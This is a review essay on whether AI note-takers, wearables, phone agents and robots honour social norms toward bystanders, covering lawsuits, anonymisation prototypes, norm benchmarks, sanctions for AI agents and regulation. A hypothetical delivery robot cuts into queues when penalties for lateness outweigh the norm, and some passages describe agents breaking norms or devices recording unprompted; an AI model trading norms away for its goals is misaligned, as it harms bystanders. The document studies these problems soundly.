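Corporate lawyers have begun ejecting AI note-takers from meetings before the meetings start, according to a *New York Times* report described in PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). A lawyer can object without accusing anyone in the room, by saying that a transcript might be used against the company in court, and acting before the meeting starts avoids interrupting it. This fits the idea that people stay silent because objecting is awkward, but lawyers may just have more to fear from transcripts than other people do.

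The direct evidence is that people comply with an intrusive request that most others, when asked to imagine it, say they would refuse. Bystanders in smart homes also say they care about avoiding confrontation. But many people who sit quietly beside a smart speaker or in a transcribed meeting may not care, and might stay quiet even if they could object easily. Meeting participants who receive a good summary also don't have to take their own notes. The plaintiffs in these lawsuits do object, but people who sue are a poor guide to how everyone else feels.

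As with camera glasses, researchers could find out by offering people an easy way to refuse. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* explains that some note-takers let only the host or subscriber manage the settings, while others let any participant pause or stop the transcription. But pressing pause is still awkward if everyone can see who did it. Researchers could give participants a private button and compare how many use it with how many speak up in meetings without one.

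### Pendants, bracelets and watches

Wearable recorders extend note-taking from meetings to shops, cafés and family dinners. In October 2026, Amazon relaunched Bee, a small listening device that costs $75. In *Bee Here Now*, Siegler (2026) calls it "pretty amazing" for the price and doubts that people understand what is coming with AI wearables. By November, an Apple Watch could also capture its wearer's conversations (Hindustan Times, *Your Apple Watch Can Listen In on Conversations*, 2026). Few people would think to ask a friend wearing a watch whether it was listening, and asking everyone who wore one would be exhausting.

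The Friend pendant has had a much worse reception. Its maker relaunched it in July 2026 at $249, twice the earlier price, and added a speaker so it can talk back. Popa (2026), in *Friend's AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price*, notes that the privacy objections have not changed. Campbell (2026), in *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse*, finds the ideas behind it about how people should use AI as off-putting as before.

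Reviewers can criticise a pendant without embarrassing a wearer in person, so their hostility doesn't show what the wearer's friends would say over dinner. But if mockery makes a pendant embarrassing to wear, as Google Glass became, wearers may leave it at home even if nobody asks them to. Mockery works best against products that people recognise, so it would do little to discourage people from wearing a watch that listens.

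Wearers may not know when their own devices are recording. In a California lawsuit, a user of Meta's glasses alleges that they recorded several of his conversations when he had not said the trigger words (Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*). If this is true, a friend may sincerely but wrongly promise that a device listens only when spoken to.

### Being called back onstage at home

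Coggins (2023) argues in *Called Back Onstage* that a home robot could disturb people's privacy even if it recorded nothing. Coggins bases this argument on Goffman's comparison of social life to theatre. In public, people play parts such as waiter, teacher or customer, and adjust their behaviour to what others expect. This is tiring, so they also need time offstage, and the home is the main place they can expect it.

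People usually take on these roles without thinking, as Coggins does when meeting a student in the street. Designers of social robots try to trigger the same habit so that people treat a robot as they would a helper or a pupil. Coggins argues that when such a robot starts a conversation at home, it prompts people to perform again in the place where they had stopped performing.

In Coggins's example, a couple are discussing a holiday when a robot assistant interrupts to ask for commands. It invites them to act as its superiors when they want to relax and make plans together. Coggins considers this a loss of privacy because it takes time away from rest, personal choices and close relationships. A human visitor would usually notice that the couple were busy, but Coggins knew of no robot designed to recognise signals such as avoiding eye contact.

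One objection is that nobody has to buy a social robot. Coggins replies that people rarely notice when something prompts them to act as if they had an audience, so buyers are unlikely to consider this effect. The objection is even weaker for guests and children, who didn't choose the robot.

Coggins acknowledges that the argument is mainly conceptual. Answering a robot may be no more tiring than dealing with a beeping washing machine, especially once the novelty has worn off. Heyselaar's finding that people no longer treat desktop computers as human gives this some support. But a robot that turns to face someone and asks a question is harder to ignore than a desktop computer. Researchers could test this by comparing how often a talking robot and a silent one interrupt what families are doing, and how people feel afterwards.

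An assistant can also embarrass people by what it reveals. A smart speaker might remind its owner about a job interview in front of the owner's boss. The boss may politely pretend not to have heard, but will still know about the interview. Warin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!*, attribute such problems to smart speakers' limited ability to reason about social context. They gave 944 people in Germany and Singapore imagined situations and compared their preferences for how a speaker should respond with those of AI systems. A pendant that replies aloud could cause similar problems anywhere its wearer goes.

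### AI on the telephone

People who answer the phone usually let the caller explain what they want before refusing. A human caller spends as much time on each call as the person who answers, which limits how many people one caller can bother. AI callers mostly remove this limit. If a company's software made 10,000 calls and each person listened politely for two minutes, the calls would take up about 333 hours of other people's time and hardly any of the company's. A human-sounding voice would probably keep them listening longer, because people don't want to hang up on a person.

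In the lawsuits so far, AI has answered calls more often than it has made them. One plaintiff says she called a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound AI. According to Bleicher and Landis, she alleges that the agent transcribed the conversation, took her name and card number, and kept the information to improve SoundHound's models. She had heard a notice that the call "will be recorded", but argues that it gave her no reason to expect another company to use the conversation for its own purposes.

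In August 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss a similar case against ConverseNow, whose assistant had taken a call to Domino's (Wilson Sonsini, *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider*, 2025). Early rulings on AI and privacy have been mixed, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A caller who knows that a machine has answered can hang up without offending anyone, but then has to order another way.

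## Attempts to build machines that honour the norms

Engineers have started to build machines that meet some of the conditions these norms depend on. They have worked mostly on showing people what a machine is paying attention to, and much less on making machines subject to sanctions. They have tried few of these remedies outside a laboratory.

### A robot that glances and looks away

Garcia, Gallo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Civil Inattention through Gaze for Social Robot Navigation Scenarios*, propose a way for service robots to show civil inattention. When a delivery robot detects someone in a corridor, it looks at them to show it has noticed them. If the person turns their head towards the robot, it looks back towards its destination and drives on as normal. If the person doesn't look up, perhaps because they are reading a phone, the robot assumes they haven't seen it, slows down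 and leaves more room.

The extra caution would help people who don't notice robots because they are looking elsewhere, as pedestrians in Seoul often did. But if people glanced at robots as rarely as passers-by in the Finnish street study glanced at the woman in everyday clothes, the robot would have to slow down for about half the people it met, even though many of them would have seen it out of the corner of their eye. An operator with deliveries to make would be tempted to make it less cautious.

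The proposal has no results yet. Garcia and colleagues plan to have people pass the robot in a narrow corridor and at junctions, and to compare it with robots that look only where they are going, glance for a fixed time, or stare. They will measure how far people stray from the path they would otherwise have taken and how often they stop suddenly. The earlier experiments they cite are fairly encouraging. In one, people smiled or nodded at a robot that turned its torso slightly as it approached. In another, a robot that pointed to the lane it meant to take was easier to understand than one that looked at the lane, though looking seemed more natural and less intrusive.

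Looking away is misleading if the robot's cameras keep running, as with the household robot that turns its head while a hidden camera records. In this design the cameras must keep running, because the robot has to monitor the person's head to know when to look away. Garcia and colleagues discuss missed glances and crowded places among the limitations, but not this problem. If people relaxed around the robot, the planned tests would count that as a success, although some might have relaxed because they wrongly believed it had stopped watching them.

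When a robot turns away from passers-by, they may read the gesture only as a traffic signal, so it wouldn't deceive them. A camera that only steers the robot and stores nothing also differs from a stranger who stares. The gesture could be honest if the robot gave up some information about the person when it turned away, for instance by removing identifying details before storing or sending any image. Researchers working on camera glasses have already built much of the technology this would require.

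### Hiding people until they agree

*See Me If You Can* (2026) describes a protocol for camera glasses that hides bystanders by default and restores their image only if they consent. In interviews with 18 wearers and bystanders, the bystanders called the protocol essential and wanted even stronger anonymisation. The wearers appreciated the safeguards but found the pictures limiting, and wanted a version they could turn on when it was relevant.

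A note-taker that a colleague brings to a meeting transcribes anyone too polite to object, but this protocol keeps such people hidden by default, along with those who never notice the glasses. The version that wearers preferred would remove much of this protection, because the wearer would decide when other people needed it.

A related prototype, SITARA, blurs faces as the camera captures them, can replace them with synthetic ones, and decrypts the originals with consent (*Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* (2026) describes it). But software can also recognise people by their clothes, build or walk. Umair, Dev and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, therefore hide the whole body. Their system works in four steps:

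1. It detects each person and covers them with a grey rectangle before any app can save or send the picture.
2. It encrypts the original, and only a trusted third party can unlock the key.
3. The wearer's phone fills in the background, and a cloud service can add a synthetic person who makes similar movements.
4. If the bystander agrees, the third party releases the key for that person and that stretch of video.

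The system located about 98% of the people in a set of smart-glasses footage. Recognition software given only the grey rectangles identified people 10.86% of the time, no better than the 11.12% expected by chance. Movement was harder to disguise. Software retrained on the altered movements sent to the cloud still identified people 26.2% of the time, down from 90.25% without the protection. Umair and colleagues calculate that this removed 72.5% of the attacker's advantage over chance, which implies a chance level of about 2%. The attacker therefore still did more than ten times better than guessing.

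These tests assume that the wearer hasn't tampered with the device, but people have sold ways to disable the recording light on Meta's glasses. Umair and colleagues also didn't test the consent step. If wearers ask for consent face to face, nearly everyone may say yes, as the students did when an experimenter asked for their phones. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* notes that existing consent mechanisms are designed mainly for a device's user, and that negotiating with bystanders remains a separate problem.

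*BlindSpot* (2025) lets bystanders signal their privacy preferences to nearby wearable cameras with a hand gesture, a small coded light or a radio tag. They can refuse to be recorded without confronting the wearer, but they have to know about the system and do something each time.

On Meta's newer glasses, the recording light stays off when an AI feature uses the camera, for instance to translate a menu. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked for long periods, and that they care most about pictures someone means to keep. Instead of the light, the company promises steps such as removing key identifying information. The first argument is reasonable, since people do learn to ignore constant signals. But without the light, bystanders can't see whether the camera is in use, so they have to trust a promise they may never have heard of.

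### Who is meant to hear

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* helps explain why a picture can be a problem even if the wearer doesn't keep it. On this theory, privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting. Whether a flow fits those norms depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer.

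Meta's distinction between saved and unsaved pictures covers only the terms on which a picture is shared, not who receives it. If the glasses send a picture to a company's servers for analysis, the company receives it, and the person at the next table probably didn't expect that. This is true even if the wearer never sees the picture again.

A robot can also take account of who receives information. In *For You, Not for Everyone*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2026) had a robot teach 40 people some Japanese words. Partway through, a stranger or acquaintance came in and sat about two metres away. The robot then criticised the learner's speech and handwriting in scripted lines such as "I didn't know that Japanese pronunciation could be butchered like that." It spoke the criticism aloud to half the learners. For the others, it scanned the room, turned its screen away from the newcomer,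 and silently displayed the same words.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Criticism spoken aloud | Criticism shown on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's awareness of privacy | 3.36 | 5.84 |
| Robot's social competence | 3.53 | 4.85 |
| Learner's embarrassment | 3.85 | 2.75 |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, but the difference in embarrassment could be due to chance. Several learners objected to the remarks themselves, which were just as rude on a screen. The researchers assigned people to the groups alternately instead of at random, and they didn't measure what the newcomer could hear or read.

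To protect the learner, this robot had to look for other people in the room. It processed the images locally and cleared the learner's face profile after the task, so at least part of its attention ended then. The newcomer worked for the researchers and knew what the robot was doing, but an ordinary visitor would only see it looking around.

### Making way, asking and answering for it

Engineers have several ways to make robots give way, including the courtesy term and the early avoidance in *Look Further*. People also need to see in time what the robot is going to do. Pagliarani and colleagues call motion legible if it reveals the robot's goal early. In simplified form, their measure is a weighted average:

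legibility = sum of (*w* × *p*) / sum of *w*

Here *p* is the probability an observer assigns to the robot's true goal at each moment, and *w* is a weight that falls over time, so early clues count for more. Suppose a robot is going to pass on the left, and the weights at the start, middle and end of the encounter are 3, 2 and 1. If it drives straight and swerves late, an observer might assign the left a probability of 0.5, then 0.6, then 1, for a legibility of about 0.62. If it veers left at once and the probabilities are 0.9, 1 and 1, its legibility is 0.95. But exaggerating a movement can backfire, because people may find an unusually wide swerve hard to predict.

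*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) tested robots that met people head-on in a hallway. Robots that signalled which side they would pass on coordinated better with people than robots that gave no signal. Signalling the final destination was less useful. When people were distracted by another task, one form of side signalling still helped, although people no longer rated the robots differently. But clear signals don't make a robot take turns, because a robot can also signal well in advance that it won't give way.

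Requests that are hard to refuse have attracted less work. Lumer and Buschmeier (2023), in *Should robots be polite?*, interviewed 17 German speakers, most of them students, with a humanoid robot in the room. Participants mostly expected a robot to use polite phrases by rule, and did not expect the tact that people use to spare each other's feelings. So designers could probably drop the deferential wording that makes refusal awkward without making the robot seem rude. But companies have a reason to keep it, because when participants imagined meeting cleaning and delivery robots, they were more willing to move for a polite one.

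Telling people they may refuse did little in the phone experiments, so a better remedy may be for robots to ask less often. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that a robot yield or ask for clarification when it can't make its intentions clear through movement. If the robot always tried yielding first, many requests would be unnecessary.

Exposure to sanction is the hardest condition to build. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) lets AI agents that share an online environment report each other for breaking its norms, and warns them that a report may lead to a ban. A separate judge model can compare an agent's recent actions with the list of norms. Reporting depends on every agent having an identity that others can cite. A pedestrian blocked by a robot may not know which robot it was or whom to complain to.

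*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers harsher penalties for AI agents that break the law, such as deregistering them, confiscating their assets or destroying them, but gives reasons to doubt that these would work reliably. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them business, and an AI agent's motives may differ so much from a person's that threats don't deter it. The second problem matters less for delivery robots, because the companies that run them can be deterred. Pittsburgh's robot trial stopped after a wheelchair user complained publicly. Displaying a phone number on each robot that someone had to answer would give other pedestrians a little of the same power.

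### What AI models understand about norms

A robot also needs to know which norms apply. Some tests of this ask a model questions, and others have it act. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) asks models about norms in written and illustrated stories, for example about littering. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions based on first-person videos in which norms often conflict. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the model must weigh helping against keeping a safe distance. It has to choose the best action and the reason for it.

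*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) has models plan everyday tasks in 550 simulated scenes without mentioning the relevant norm to them. For example, a model can reach its destination by walking straight across the road or by using the crossing, and it can push into a queue or wait.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses arbitrary norms, so a model can't know them from its training. The model enters a simulated café or shop as a newcomer and has 200 steps to work out a hidden rule, such as which door to use or what shape the queue should take. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red cross that everybody can see. The model then has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule once.

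| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* | Answering questions about a story | GPT-4o: 98.75% with text, 92.5% with images |
| *EgoNormia* | Choosing the best action and reason | Best model in 2025: 53.7%; people: 92.4% |
| *NormAct* | Keeping an unstated norm while doing a task | Three models on average: 24.7%, though they reached the goal 67.4% of the time |
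| *NormGym* | Completing a task without breaking a hidden local rule | Claude Opus 5: 55.3%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 44.0%, or 90.7% when told the rule |

The tests use different models and tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The human score of 88% for the hidden rules also overstates typical human performance, because it uses the best performance on each rule. But two of the tests include comparisons within the same models. GPT-5.6 Sol could follow most rules it was given but was much worse at discovering rules itself. The planners in NormAct followed the norm more often after even a vague reminder, such as a mention of traffic rules. For one planner, describing the relevant objects in the scene helped more than listing general norms. That planner had apparently learned many of the norms but failed to recognise when one applied.

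Multiple-choice scores can also overstate or understate a model's ability. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *NoRA* that people often disagreed with answers marked as correct in EgoNormia because those answers neglected immediate safety. The researchers argue that a robot in a real kitchen has no list of options to choose from. They had 12 models propose actions and justify each from what was visible. The models often suggested plausible actions but struggled to connect them to the right reasons.

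The models in NormGym learned mostly from their own penalties, less from penalties given to others, and almost nothing from seeing others behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol once wrongly inferred that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without penalty, but dropped the rule only when it was penalised itself. Human participants more often reported learning by watching others, either mainly or alongside their own mistakes. Training a small model on similar rules raised its success rate from zero to 13.7%, but it still learned little from others' behaviour.

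A robot that learned manners this way would learn slowly on a pavement, because people seldom object openly. The person with the buggy in Milton Keynes or Northampton only blew out their cheeks as the robot went by. When people politely step aside without a word, the robot gets the same feedback as if nothing were wrong.

Copying what people do is no substitute for learning which norms they enforce. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a language model join a group of other models, which shared their reasoning with the newcomer only if it followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". The group also had harmless habits that it did not enforce. Newcomers copied these habits along with the rule, and kept doing so even when it put them at a disadvantage. A robot that learns this way on a pavement might pick up people's habit of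 walking while looking at their phones.

### Why arbitrary rules matter

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) argues against assuming that a robot can safely skip arbitrary rules and learn only the ones that prevent harm. It uses a model to show how rules with no direct effect on anyone's welfare, which it calls "silly rules", can make a community more stable.

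In the model, people want to belong to a group only if enough of its members enforce the rules. Serious breaches are rare, so a newcomer could wait a long time to see how the group responds to one. Minor breaches of etiquette are more common and do little harm. If people frown at someone who stands in the wrong place in a queue, the newcomer has some evidence that they would also object to theft. If a robot ignores small courtesies and nobody objects, the neighbourhood's other rules might therefore look weaker than they are.

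This effect follows from the model's assumptions, and people may not judge their neighbours by how those neighbours treat a robot. If people regard robots as outside the rules, they would learn little from a robot's rudeness about how the neighbourhood treats rude people.

In *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Leibo and colleagues (2024) suggest that people usually decide how to behave by asking, in effect, what a person like them does in a situation like this one. Communities teach the answer partly by approving of some conduct and discouraging other conduct, so it varies with place and role and changes over time. One set of manners is therefore unlikely to suit every robot.

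The theory explains well why a good robot waiter might be a bad robot nurse. It helps less when people are too polite to complain, because a lack of disapproval then looks like approval. "A person like me" is also an awkward starting point for a delivery robot. A courier with a heavy trolley may expect others to make way because the trolley is hard to stop, but the robot's only reason may be a tight schedule.

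### Knowing a norm and having a reason to keep it

As Zhao and colleagues gave the planners in NormAct more explicit hints, fewer failures came from overlooking the norm, and a larger share of the remaining failures came from conflicts between the goal and the norm. Better knowledge of the norm would not fix those failures, just as knowing that queue-jumping is rude does not always stop a person from doing it.

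A person may wait in a queue because they think it fair, fear an argument or expect to see the same people tomorrow. A machine's reason to wait has to come from its training or its instructions, which its maker controls. Suppose a delivery robot incurs a penalty of 4 for cutting into a queue and a penalty for lateness that rises to 5. Even if it can recite the rule perfectly, it will wait when it has time and cut in when it doesn't, because the penalties make the norm something to trade off against lateness.

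*Superintelligence and Law* describes an alternative based on what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view. Someone with this attitude accepts a rule as a standard for their own conduct, rather than only weighing the consequences of being caught. An AI agent with this attitude would comply even when nobody could punish it. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built on optimisation can't respond to norms in this way. Engineers can configure them to follow rules, it says, but norms depend on context in ways that no finite list of rules can capture. It concludes that companies should manage such systems as instruments and not present them as agents with their own judgement.

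Pedestrians need a robot to give way even when it is late, when nobody is watching and when yielding is against its owner's interests, whether or not it can accept a norm. Researchers can test this by tightening the robot's deadline and checking whether it gives way less often. If it does, its yielding depends partly on having time to spare.

Designers can write some norms as fixed requirements instead of assigning a penalty to breaking each one. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) does this for an assistive robot. Experts and users state the rules in a formal language, and software looks for pairs of rules that the robot can't always obey together. A rule to keep a patient's condition private might conflict with one to call for help if the patient falls while a visitor is in the room. The designers then have to decide which rule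 takes priority before the robot faces the situation. If they can't find a stable combination of rules and abilities, the method treats the robot as infeasible. The method works best for norms that people can state clearly, which they can't do for many of the norms Goffman described.

### What developers and lawmakers require

Anthropic and OpenAI have published principles for their language models. Under Anthropic's constitution (January 2026), Claude should be considerate towards people it isn't working for. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest with the other side but needn't represent their interests. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Bystanders usually haven't given the model instructions, so their protection presumably depends mostly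 on the last four. Neither document governs a robot steered by separate software, so a robot whose language model follows these principles could still have a navigation system that never yields.

Disclosure law addresses machines that people could mistake for humans. If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires its provider to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This should help someone who answers a call from a human-sounding machine. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty.

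A duty to disclose AI does much less for someone who meets a robot, because anyone can see that a robot is a machine. They can't see who sent it, whether it is recording, or whether a person is controlling it remotely. People who met the delivery robots in Seoul needed to know that there was a human behind the robots, and disclosing the AI wouldn't tell them that.

Safety standards also partly overlook pedestrians. The 2014 edition of EN ISO 13482 covers personal care robots: mobile servants, machines that assist people's movements, and machines that carry people. A pavement delivery robot doesn't fit easily into any of these groups. The standard is also about physical hazards, so a robot could in principle satisfy it by never touching anyone, even if it made everyone jump aside. ISO 4448, the draft standard for public mobile robots, comes closer to addressing this problem.

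Some rules make it harder for robots to be polite. Fiedler, who studies the ethics of public robots in Berlin, writes in *What's appropriate?!* that mobile robots in traffic may generally use sound only as a warning and need a special permit to speak. Without one, Fiedler points out, a street robot cannot legally say hello. The same restriction keeps it from apologising, though it also spares pedestrians recorded pleas to let the robot past.

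### Whether robots should keep unfair norms

Fiedler also argues that robots should not simply adopt a society's norms, because some of those norms are oppressive. A single fixed set of manners would reflect some groups and exclude others. A robot that adapted to each person might address an elderly white woman in German but assume that a person of colour speaks English.

A robot could acquire such a norm without anyone choosing it. In the Finnish street study, passers-by stared far more often at the woman when she wore a niqab. If engineers trained a robot's gaze on recordings of such encounters, it could learn to stare at women in niqabs, and it would rate well if judged on how closely it matched human behaviour.

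Fiedler discusses two alternatives. In the first, Brey and Dainow build six values into the design process: human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. In the second, Zhu and colleagues draw on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's work and ask whether a robot expands what people can do and be. Fiedler acknowledges that both remain largely conceptual, and encourages engineers to build robots that defy established norms and surprise people.

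There are good reasons to be cautious about letting companies choose which norms their robots follow. People rely on norms to predict each other, and a robot that behaves unexpectedly in a narrow corridor may be a nuisance or a danger. A company that decides which norms should survive also has considerable power over people who never chose its product, and it may judge norms unjust because they slow its deliveries.

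Designers can avoid part of the dispute by separating norms that coordinate people from norms that rank them. A robot can keep to whichever side of the pavement local people use without leaving anyone worse off. But a habit of staring at some people while politely ignoring others harms those who are stared at. A robot can drop that habit without surprising anybody by politely ignoring everyone, a courtesy the favoured group already gets.

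Equal treatment can still conflict with consideration. Fiedler suggests that robots should not analyse personal data to change how they treat individuals, yet a robot that doesn't recognise a walking frame can't identify a pedestrian who needs longer to move aside. It could instead allow everyone that much time, which would protect the slowest pedestrians without classifying anyone but would slow the operator's deliveries.
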